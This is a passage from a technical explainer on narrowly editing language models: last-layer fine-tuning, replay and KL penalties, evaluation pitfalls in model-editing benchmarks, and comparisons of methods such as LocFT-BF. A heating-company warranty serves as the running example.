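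*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general form of this rule for training any set of weights, based on work by Ren and Sutherland. The effect of one sample on another prompt depends on the error $p-y$, the other prompt's current probabilities, and how similar the two inputs are from the model's perspective. In an ordinary network this similarity can change during training, although *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found it fairly stable in an experiment on handwritten digits. When only $W$ changes, the similarity is $h\cdot h'$ and stays constant, so the company can compute the overlaps before training and see which prompts are most exposed to the change.

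After many steps, the total change is a sum of terms $c_i h_i^{\top}$, one for each sample token, where $c_i$ is a column of score changes. Any context whose vector is at right angles to all the sample vectors keeps its old scores. But 12,000 vectors can easily span all 4,096 dimensions, and then no such context exists.

The model uses the same output matrix $W$ for every token it writes. Training against "rest assured" lowers the score of "rest" in contexts where the phrase would begin. The same row of $W$ scores "rest" in "drain the rest of the system", so that sentence becomes less likely too, to the extent that the contexts overlap. If the output layer has a bias term, training changes it by $-\eta(p-y)$, which shifts each token's score by the same amount in every context.

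### What the last layer cannot reach

The closer the two pumps' final vectors are, the more the output matrix must change to separate them. Let $d$ be the change in the difference between the rows for "five" and "two". To raise the Tern 2's gap by 1 without changing the cheaper pump's gap, $d$ must satisfy $d\cdot(h-h') = 1$, so its length must be at least $1/\|h-h'\|$. In the example, the vectors are 0.63 apart, and the shortest $d$ that meets both conditions has length 1.67. If the vectors were 0.01 apart, the length would have to be at least 100, and a change that large would disturb many other answers.

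The last layer also can't redo a calculation that earlier layers got wrong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) trained only the output matrix of the base versions of Llama 2 to match the next-token probabilities of the chat versions. This shows how much of the chat models' extra training one matrix can reproduce.

| Test | Base model | New output matrix | Chat model |
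|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new matrix fully reproduced the chat models' safety scores, but it closed only a little over half of the gap between the base and chat models in mathematics. On a sample question about the cost of some pastries, the base model opened with a heading and added up the wrong numbers. With the new matrix, it began "To find the total cost", worked through the items in order, and added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. At the first digit of the total, the chat model gave 6 a higher probability than 8, while the base model did the reverse.

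The model probably improved at mathematics because the frozen layers read the different opening word picked by the new output matrix and continue from it, so a change of style can lead to better reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and that the new matrix removed almost all of that difference. This is encouraging for "rest assured", which is a matter of style. However, as with the safety prefix of Arif and colleagues, the safety scores alone don't show that the change was narrow.

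Experiments that train several late layers, rather than only the last one, show a similar divide. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, Qwen-3-32B answered general-knowledge questions in the intended language only 8% of the time. Training the final layers, 3% to 5% of the parameters, raised language consistency above 98%, about the same as full fine-tuning. They report no loss of task accuracy in either of their two models, but Bloom-7.1B's accuracy in mathematics was below 1% before training, so it had almost no room to fall.

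Mathematics training gives the opposite result. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained one quarter of Llama3-8B's layers at a time and tested the model on GSM8K. The model scored 60.7% after training the first eight layers and 31.6% after training the last eight. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters in OLMo2-7B and got 37.5% on the same test with adapters in the middle layers, compared with 28% with adapters in all layers. Training only the top fifth of the layers did worse.

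Zhao and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the top layers the most. The study of personalised code models described earlier chose the last block for that reason. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests this is a poor reason, at least for reasoning tasks, because the layers that change most in full training aren't necessarily the best ones to train alone.

### Classifiers that relied on a misleading cue

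The best evidence for training only the last layer comes from classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied models that had learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can do well in training by relying on the background.

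They trained each network in the usual way, froze it and threw away its last layer. They then fitted a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed those for irrelevant features toward zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
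|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The new layer could do this because the network had learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. The old last layer had just given the backgrounds too much weight. One model was trained without any waterbirds on land or land birds on water. It scored 38.4% on its worst group, but about 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

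The averages fell because the cue helps on the common groups. For a developer who wants a narrow change, this drop is a side effect, and on CivilComments it was almost 5 points.

Last-layer retraining failed where the network had never learned the right feature properly. Kirichenko and colleagues joined pictures of digits to pictures of cars and trucks, so that the digit always predicted the vehicle. Because the digit was such an easy and reliable cue, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. Retraining only the last layer can also fall well short of training the whole network. In an ImageNet model, fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. The share was 81% when the whole network was trained on those images.

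Puzzlingly, later work reported gains even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that training squeezes the features of each class together and that fresh data reverses this. They found no strong sign of squeezing on the same four datasets, even after three times the usual amount of training.

They then varied the balance of the training data and the held-out data separately, with minority groups ranging from 5% of the size of the majority groups to the same size. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. This also explains some of the earlier gains. Researchers often retrain on the Waterbirds validation set, which has 467 land birds on land and 466 on water, whereas the training set has 3,498 on land and 184 on water.

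The balance of the held-out data doesn't fully explain the results. On CivilComments, the correlations between the worst-group accuracy of retrained models and that of ordinary models were above 0.99, but on CelebA they ranged from 0.35 to 0.93, depending on that balance. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

The choice of samples matters at least as much as the choice of layer. If every warranty sample at the heating company says "five", nothing in the training connects that answer to the Tern 2 in particular. The samples also need to include questions about the cheaper pump's warranty and the Tern 2's noise level.

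### When another layer is the better choice

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block of an image classifier at a time and froze the rest. The best block to train depended on how the new data differed from the old. The first block was best for blurred or noisy images, and a middle block was best for new subtypes of a known class, such as unfamiliar vegetables. The last layer was best when the images stayed the same but the correct labels changed. In one such test, which reversed the numbering of the ten classes, training only the last layer gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for training the whole network.

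A single unit that computes $v\max(0, bx)$, initially with $b = v = 1$ and only positive inputs, illustrates their proofs for two-layer networks. If the inputs become negative, the hidden value is always zero, so changing $v$ can't restore the original outputs, but setting $b = -1$ does. If the target outputs change sign instead, setting $v = -1$ works, but no choice of $b$ can make the output negative.

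Lee and colleagues also damaged parts of a network by adding noise to their weights. With noise in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%. With noise in the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8%, and retraining the block before it gave 92.0%. So the damaged part isn't always the one that has to be retrained, which fits what Hase and colleagues found for edited facts.

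A rule for choosing the right layer would avoid the need to try them all. Lee and colleagues gave higher learning rates to layers whose gradients were large relative to their weights. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets but usually fell short of tuning the best single block. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) tested a related rule that picks layers by their gradients on misclassified images. In a small image classifier, the rule's choice ranked 11th among all 35 ways to choose three of seven layer groups, no better than chance. Pasichnyk withdrew an earlier claim that the rule worked. Low gradients did reliably identify the layers that were most harmful to retrain. The study covers only one architecture, but few others have compared a selection rule with every alternative.

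The best layers to train can also depend on the training loss, as *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found for models that adapt while in use. Last-layer fine-tuning also depends on whether the final features contain what the new task needs. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of an image transformer. The final layer worked well on data similar to the original training data, but intermediate layers became more useful as the data became less similar. For networks that approximate physical simulations, *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) found that training only the output layer and the normalization weights was worse than training a new network from scratch in three of four settings, and no better in the fourth.

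### Replaying ordinary data and penalising divergence

Early stopping limits how far the weights move, but it doesn't control which other answers change. A developer can control that by adding ordinary data to the training set, a method researchers call replay. In the three-word example, suppose each step uses the Tern 2 sample and one for the cheaper pump, whose answer is "two". After two steps, the model gives "five" a probability of 53% for the Tern 2 and "two" a probability of 54% for the cheaper pump. The second sample makes training use the dimension in which the two vectors differ.

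Ordinary samples with known answers can be hard to collect, and the original training data may be unavailable. The developer can instead hold the new model to the original model's own predictions $p_0$ on ordinary prompts $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the output matrix, the penalty's gradient on one ordinary context $h'$ is $\beta(p-p_0)h'^{\top}$. This is the earlier gradient with the original probabilities in place of the wanted answer, so the penalty amounts to replay with the original model's predictions as labels. The penalty also keeps the problem convex.

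The penalty has no effect at first, because $p$ equals $p_0$. After one step on the Tern 2 sample, the probability of "two" for the cheaper pump has fallen from 61% to 37%, and the penalty pushes it back up. For small changes, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the shift in scores, averaged over the ordinary prompts. ROME's covariance matrix limits a similar average, so the penalty provides some of the protection that a plain gradient step lacks.

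*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training strategies on models that predict the forces between atoms. Replay, with either original labels or the model's own predictions, was the only approach that consistently kept the models reliable outside the new data. It needed a learning rate about ten times lower than plain fine-tuning did. Plain fine-tuning worked better when only one chemical system mattered. These models are very different from language models, so the result supports replay in general more than any particular setting.

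Tompa and colleagues gave the new data and the replayed data separate output layers on top of shared layers that were also learning. That separation would not carry over to last-layer fine-tuning. The shared layers are frozen there, so replay through a separate output layer can't protect the new one, and the same matrix has to learn from both the new and the replayed data.

They also advise against weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero and so away from their original values. A penalty on the distance from the original weights, such as $\lambda\|W - W_0\|^2$, avoids that problem, but it penalizes changes equally in all directions, whether or not ordinary text uses them. Lee and colleagues tried a penalty on weight changes while training all layers, and it beat plain fine-tuning on only three of their seven datasets.

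Replay and divergence penalties protect only contexts that resemble the chosen prompts. The developer also has to leave out prompts about whatever they want to change. If the heating company draws its ordinary prompts from old customer chats, some will be about the Tern 2's warranty, and the penalty will pull the model back towards "two years".

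## How can one test that nothing else changed?

Customers can word their questions in endless ways, so no test can prove that an edit changed nothing else. A developer can only ask the model a sample of questions before and after the change and count the differences. The usefulness of that count depends on which questions the developer asks and how they score the answers. Many published studies of model editing scored the answers too generously.

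### Four scores for one warranty

Write $f(x)$ for the answer a model gives to prompt $x$, with $f_\theta$ for the original model and $f_{\theta_e}$ for the edited one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The four usual scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Reliability} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f_{\theta_e}(x_e)=y_e]\\
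\text{Generalization} &= \mathbb{E}_{x\in N(x_e,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f_{\theta_e}(x)=y_e]\\
\text{Locality} &= \mathbb{E}_{x\in O(x_e,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f_{\theta_e}(x)=f_{\theta}(x)]\\
\text{Portability} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\in P(x_e,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}[f_{\theta_e}(x)=a]
\end{aligned}$$

$N$ contains rephrasings of the edited prompt, $O$ contains unrelated prompts, and $P$ contains questions whose answers follow from the new fact, each with its own correct answer $a$. Yao and colleagues introduced portability because the rephrasings in earlier tests often changed only a few words. They used three kinds of question, listed in the middle rows of this table.

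| Score | Question to the assistant | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How long is the warranty on the Tern 2? (the prompt used for the edit) | Five years |
| Generalization | What warranty does a Tern 2 come with? | Five years |
| Portability: another name | How long is the Tern Mark II covered for? | Five years |
| Portability: reversed | Which of your pumps has a five-year warranty? | The Tern 2 |
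| Portability: one more step | I bought a Tern 2 in March 2024. When does my cover end? | March 2029 |
| Locality | How long is the warranty on the cheaper pump? | Whatever the model answered before |

The reversed question is a valid test only if no other pump has a five-year warranty. Portability can be far lower than generalization. Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME. On one question set, the edited model correctly answered 95% of rephrased questions, but only 37% of questions that used another name for the subject and 51% of those that needed one more reasoning step.

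Locality measures how closely the edited model's answers match the original's, whether or not those answers were correct. If the original model was wrong about the cheaper pump, a high locality score means the edited model is still wrong. For the "rest assured" edit, reliability would be the share of ordinary answers that omit the phrase, and the locality prompts would include the letter that should keep it.

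Researchers usually also measure how well the model retains its capabilities. *SCAN* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions of reliability, generalization and locality, and adds tests of general ability on sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

### Why early scores were too high

The formulas don't define what it means for a model to "give" an answer. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), the most widely used success score requires only that the new answer have a lower loss than the old one. Suppose an edited model gives "five" a probability of 20%, "two" 10% and "ten" 60%. The edit counts as a success, yet the assistant will usually tell customers ten years. Suresh and Hariharan used a score of this kind when they measured 99% success for AlphaEdit.

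Another common method is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. Suppose the target is "five years from installation" and each word is one token. The model predicts "two" instead of "five" for the first word. It is then given "five" and correctly predicts "years", "from" and "installation", each time with the correct preceding words supplied. It scores 75% even though it got the number of years wrong, which is the only detail that matters here.

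Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited only answers that a model had got wrong. They tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, except for one combination that did not work, and started each edit from the original model. Average reliability was about 96% under the usual scoring, but 38.9% when the models wrote freely and another language model judged the answers. For Llama-2-7b-chat alone, the second figure was 38.5%.

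The same change in scoring cut reliability to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, the two datasets that most earlier studies used, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

The team then changed the test one part at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store new facts in modules added to the model. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

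| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model writes freely, cut off at the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
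| Model writes until it stops naturally | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For most methods, the last step lowered scores the most. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times or adding that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of the drop comes from the models failing to stop rather than getting the fact wrong. Without task instructions, the last step lowered ROME's score by 48 points instead of 23. Whatever the cause, an answer like "five years, or two years from purchase" still serves a customer badly.

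Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row without restoring the model between edits, and average reliability fell to about 10%. In that test, GRACE kept every unrelated answer unchanged but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. A method that does nothing has perfect locality, so a locality score means little without a reliability score.

Practice has changed only partly since then. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model write freely but stops it at the length of the target, so the test misses any errors the model would make after that point. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores for both free writing and teacher forcing.

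*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. A language-model judge avoids this problem, but it evaluates only the text of the answer, so it can't detect whether the old fact is still in the model and could reappear under another prompt.

### Comparing whole distributions

Locality usually compares only the model's most likely answer before and after the edit, so it can miss a large shift in the probabilities. Suppose the edit changes the model's probabilities for the cheaper pump's warranty from 90% "two", 8% "five" and 2% "ten" to 55%, 43% and 2%. The top answer is still "two", so locality records no change. But chat assistants often sample their words according to these probabilities, and 43% of customers would then read "five".

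The Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier as a training penalty, also works as a test. With $p$ for the original probabilities over the vocabulary $V$ and $p'$ for the edited ones,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_{t\in V} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}.$$

In the example this is $0.9\log(0.9/0.55) + 0.08\log(0.08/0.43) = 0.31$. Computing it requires the probability of every token, which a developer with access to the weights can easily get. An average over many prompts can hide a few large changes, so the developer also needs to read the worst cases individually.

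### Questions at increasing distance

In many datasets, the locality prompts are so unrelated to the edit that only severe damage to the model would change its answers. QAEdit pairs an edit about whom Grete Stern married with a question about when a clock tower in London was built. The equivalent for the heating company would be to edit the model's answer about the Tern 2's warranty and then ask it for the capital of Peru.

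Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, fill in the range between. They use "ripple effect" for unwanted changes in related knowledge, and measure it as a curve. If $U(\theta, c)$ is a model's accuracy on questions about concept $c$, an intervention that turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$ costs

$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c),$$

and the curve gives the average cost over all concepts $c'$ at distance $x$ from the target $c$:

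$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\ \Delta(c').$$

They applied this to unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge, in this case knowledge of hazardous biology. A language model extracted 584 seed topics from an existing test. For each topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, giving 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the ten nearest articles cover other flu viruses, those ranked 100 to 250 cover virology more generally, and those beyond 500 include a database program and lists of films.

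Eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct all did the most damage near the target and generally less farther from it, though two of them, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep losses across the whole range. Earlier work had scored the same eight methods on MMLU and reported little loss. For another method, ELM, the curve of damage against distance was nearly the same in four model families, so its shape may depend more on the method than on the model.

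Accuracy fell much further on the original test questions than on the generated questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. That may be right, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways. For example, option C is the correct answer to 44% of the generated questions, so a model that retained none of the knowledge could still score 44% by always picking C.

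Human raters agreed with the ranking in 85% to 97% of cases when one topic was very close and the other far away, but no more often than chance when both were far. So broad bands of distance are more trustworthy than exact ranks. The search can also confuse two senses of a word. For the herbicide Agent Orange, it found an album of the same name and the colour orange, and for the Tern 2 it would probably find seabirds.

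The heating company could build the bands by hand, with other facts about the Tern 2 in the nearest band, the warranties of the company's other pumps farther out, and heating in general farthest away. The definition allows any measure of distance, so the company could also rank prompts by how much their keys or final vectors overlap with the Tern 2's, because that overlap determines where the weight edits described earlier leak. Rinberg and colleagues found the fading in unlearning, and it may not hold for an edit to one fact.

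### A model protocol

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested their edits more thoroughly than most. Their method stops a model from reproducing a passage of its training text. It finds MLP neurons that help produce the passage and changes what they add to the residual stream, making at most five such changes per passage in the main setting. Most of the tests used OLMo-7B.

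The first step was to check that each fault was real. Teacher forcing suggested 6,831 passages that the model might have memorised, but the model closely reproduced only 634 of them when it wrote freely from the opening words. Editing the model to remove the other 6,197 would fix nothing, even though a later test would find that the model doesn't recite them.

After each edit, they generated 21 continuations per passage, using several ways of choosing the next token. The most probable continuation still closely matched the passage in 14.5% of cases, but at least one of the 21 did in 24.5%. For a rival method, REVS, the figures were 12.6% and 32.0%, so REVS looked better only when they checked a single continuation. The heating company should likewise sample many answers to each question before it concludes that the model no longer says "rest assured".

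**Same-target controls** test whether an edit that makes a token less likely in one passage also makes it less likely elsewhere. For each edit, Hakimi and colleagues collected other sentences in which the suppressed tokens were the right next words and the original model predicted them correctly. After the edit, the model got 19.3% of these wrong. For the heating company, the controls would be sentences such as "open the two bleed valves" and "drain the rest of the system".

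**Random contexts and general tasks.** They also measured the KL divergence in 20 random contexts per edit, the model's accuracy on three general test sets, and its predictions of Wikipedia text. The average divergence was only 0.0004, and no task score changed by more than 0.4 points. These broad tests therefore showed almost none of the damage seen in the same-target controls.

Applying the same kind of change to randomly chosen neurons in the same layers left every passage recoverable, so disturbing those layers was not enough alone to prevent recovery.

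**Cumulative edits.** Finally, they applied 100 edits to one model without restoring it, in three different orders. Perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.6. It had risen by 1.3 after 50 edits and by an average of 53 after 100, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order. Passing a test after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass after 100. All three runs used the same 100 passages, so they can't show how much the result depends on the choice of edits.

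Hakimi and colleagues also checked how the passages had disappeared. One variant of the method kept recovery down to 18%, but in 90% of cases the model produced an end-of-text marker within the first 20 tokens. Similarly, a test that only checks whether an assistant has stopped using the phrase "rest assured" would pass one that breaks off mid-sentence.

The protocol's final test includes 240 passages that the researchers had used while developing the method, so the success figures may be slightly too high. A developer can easily avoid this by testing only on new passages.

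### What multiple-choice tests miss

Harabor and colleagues warned in November 2026 that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Many of these benchmarks never ask the model to write anything and only compare the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. For example, an edit might cut the probabilities of four options from 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% to 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%, with most of the remaining probability going to a repeat of the previous word. The first option is still the most likely of the four, so the score doesn't change, but in conversation the model would repeat itself endlessly.

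The experiments of Hakimi and colleagues fit this explanation. The steering vector they tried as an alternative to their edits made the model's text more repetitive. Yet it lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests by only 1.0 and 1.5 points, and did not change the score on a test with answers of up to ten tokens.

The same weakness can make an edit look more successful than it is. A model may pick "five years" from a list and still write "two years" when a customer asks. *RippleBench* uses only multiple-choice questions, so its curves could fail to show both kinds of error. Such tests are easy to run and useful for finding lost knowledge, but testing a chat assistant also requires reading whole answers.

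### A test plan for the heating company

The company should set its pass marks before testing and split its prompts into two groups. It should use one group to choose the layer and strength of each repair, and the other only once, for the final test. That test should run with the real system prompt and both repairs in place, and let every answer finish.

| Prompts | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Tern 2 warranty questions: rephrased, reversed and needing one more step | Share of 20 sampled answers per question that give or correctly use five years |
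| Other facts about the Tern 2, and other pumps' warranties | Answers that were right before and are now wrong, checked against the product sheets |
| Sentences in which "two" or "rest" is the right next word | Share that the model no longer predicts |
| Customers' letters containing "rest assured", for proofreading | Share in which the phrase survives |
| 300 old customer chats, drawn at random | KL divergence, and which of two unlabelled answers a support worker prefers |
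| General tests, including some with long written answers | Change in score, unfinished answers and repetition |

The old chats also give a rough upper limit on damage that nobody thought to look for. If an edit spoiled 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer. Finding none therefore suggests a rate below 1%, which could still mean nearly 100 bad answers in 10,000 chats. A model's answers can also vary between runs without any edit, so the company should first compare the original model with itself and count only differences beyond that level.

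The next test is a random-edit control. For the warranty, the company can replace the direction that the rank-one update writes with a random one of the same length, leaving the rest of the update unchanged. For the phrase, it can replace the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. Ten random versions are better than one, since a single direction may be unusually harmless. If the random versions reduce "rest assured" as much as the real vector does, the real vector isn't specific to the phrase. If they spoil as many old chats as the real edit does, the size of the edit is probably the cause, and a weaker one is worth trying.

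To choose between methods, the company needs to adjust each one until it corrects the same share of the tuning prompts, say 95%, and then compare what else it changed. Without that adjustment, an edit that corrects 99% of the warranty answers and spoils 4% of the others can't be ranked against one that corrects 80% and spoils 1%. Counting changed weights doesn't make the comparison fair. After 100 passages, the edits of Hakimi and colleagues had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS had, with far fewer updates.

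The results hold only for the steering strength tested, as Hewitt's four-task vector showed. If an engineer later increases the strength because a few customers still see "rest assured", the company needs to run all the tests again.

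## Which method makes the change more reliable?

Published comparisons of editing methods mostly use thousands of trivia facts, and for years they ranked plain fine-tuning near the bottom. The usual explanation was that fine-tuning overfits the new answers and overwrites old knowledge. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to how earlier studies ran fine-tuning, in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*.

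### How the baseline went wrong

One common baseline, FT-L, trains the model on only the last token of the answer. If the right answer is "five years", FT-L trains only on "years", which also ends the wrong answer "two years", so the model isn't trained to produce the right number. After 1,000 edits with FT-L, each of three models gave the new answer at most 0.6% of the time. FT-M trains on every token of the answer and does far better.

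The order of training also matters a lot. Editing benchmarks present requests one at a time, so researchers trained the model on one request until it had learned the answer, then moved on to the next and never came back. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole set of samples several times. Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a standard question set, updating the weights after every sample in both. The last column is an average over general tasks such as mathematics and translation.

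| Method and model | Reliability, depth-first to breadth-first | Generalization | General tasks (unedited model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, LLaMA3-8B | 75.3% to 99.7% | 67.2% to 91.8% | 28.3% to 39.3% (57.3%) |
| FT-M, Mistral-7B | 41.1% to 100% | 24.6% to 83.5% | 18.1% to 15.6% (44.8%) |
| FT-M, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% to 99.8% | 34.6% to 77.6% | 25.4% to 34.3% (58.5%) |
| AdaLoRA, LLaMA3-8B | 3.8% to 90.5% | 3.3% to 69.7% | 44.8% to 49.9% (57.3%) |

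To find out which edits were lost, the team split the 1,000 samples into five groups and trained on one group after another. After depth-first training, LLaMA3-8B gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, all five groups reached 97% or more by the fifth pass.

Changing the order did not prevent the damage to general ability, as the last column shows. Mini-batches reduced the damage by averaging the gradient over several samples before each update. The gradient from a single sample is noisy, and that noise accumulates over a thousand updates. Larger batches substantially raised FT-M's scores on general tasks but slightly reduced generalization.

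### Which layer to train

In the search over 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B described earlier, reliability was high almost everywhere, so the choice of location depended on generalization to rephrased questions and on general ability. Generalization was highest around layers 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP generalized better, while training a single MLP matrix did less damage to general ability.

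The team prioritized general ability, reasoning that more varied training samples can improve generalization afterwards, so they chose the down-projection of layer 22 of 32. The result supports training one matrix about two thirds of the way up the model rather than the last block, where generalization was falling.

A developer with different priorities could reasonably choose another layer. The heating company, for example, might do better with an early layer, because its customers word their questions in many ways and one warranty correction harms general ability much less than 1,000 edits do.

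For larger models, where a full search takes too much compute, the team picked a layer at the same relative depth as the best one in a smaller model. Qwen2.5-7B did best when they trained the seventh of its 28 layers, so they trained the twentieth of 80 in the 72B version. This worked well, but so did training the larger model's seventh layer.

### The main comparison: 3,000 facts

Yang and colleagues' method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, mini-batches and a chosen location. They compared it with six editing methods on 3,000 facts from each of three datasets, letting the models write their answers freely. For every method, they also added an end-of-text marker to the target answers, which should prevent much of the rambling that lowered scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. In the ZsRE results below, each cell gives reliability, generalization and the average on general tasks.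 RLEdit trains an editor network, as MEND does, and UltraEdit computes its updates with simple linear algebra.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | –, –, 57.3% | –, –, 44.8% | –, –, 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 26.2%, 23.3%, 25.7% | 24.3%, 19.6%, 18.1% | 39.6%, 32.1%, 47.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5%, 40.6%, 54.7% | 3.3%, 3.0%, 15.1% | 2.7%, 2.3%, 16.3% |
| RLEdit | 66.7%, 59.4%, 57.4% | 26.1%, 19.5%, 21.3% | 54.6%, 47.6%, 60.7% |
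| UltraEdit | 34.9%, 22.7%, 55.9% | 40.4%, 23.4%, 44.2% | 40.1%, 19.8%, 59.3% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0%, 75.8%, 57.0% | 98.9%, 49.6%, 42.7% | 98.9%, 74.4%, 59.1% |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the runner-up by an average of 34 points. In a much larger test of 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, its reliability was 99.8% and its generalization 57.6%, and the model's average score on general tasks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

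It is clearer that LocFT-BF leads than by how much. Yang and colleagues searched for the best location in each model for their own method, but for its rivals they tuned only the batch size and otherwise kept the published settings. Those settings can be poor, as Ye and colleagues found with MEMIT's learning rate. AlphaEdit collapsed on Mistral and Qwen and badly damaged the models' general ability, but this looks more like a bad fit to those models than a fair test of the method. On another dataset, COUNTERFACT, with LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 94.3% reliability and LocFT-BF 99.7%, and AlphaEdit did better on the generalization prompts.

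LocFT-BF also revisits every edit during training, while a method that handles requests as they arrive does not. According to the LocFT-BF paper, a developer can handle new edits by retraining on the whole collection each time one arrives. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit, training on 3,000 edits takes under 14 minutes. Building up to that collection would take about two weeks of training in total if the developer retrained after every edit, or three and a half hours if they retrained after every hundredth. The approach is therefore practical if corrections can wait a little.

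LocFT-BF was weakest at generalization. On COUNTERFACT, it made Qwen2.5-7B give the new answer to 99.7% of the edited prompts but only 11.8% of the generalization prompts. Those prompts put unrelated text before the question rather than rephrasing it, such as a stranger's name before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already train with random text in front of each prompt. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF five such versions of every prompt, its generalization score rose from 11.8% to 44.9% in Qwen, from 33.2% to 50.9% in LLaMA3-8B, and from 39.5% to 49.7% in Mistral.

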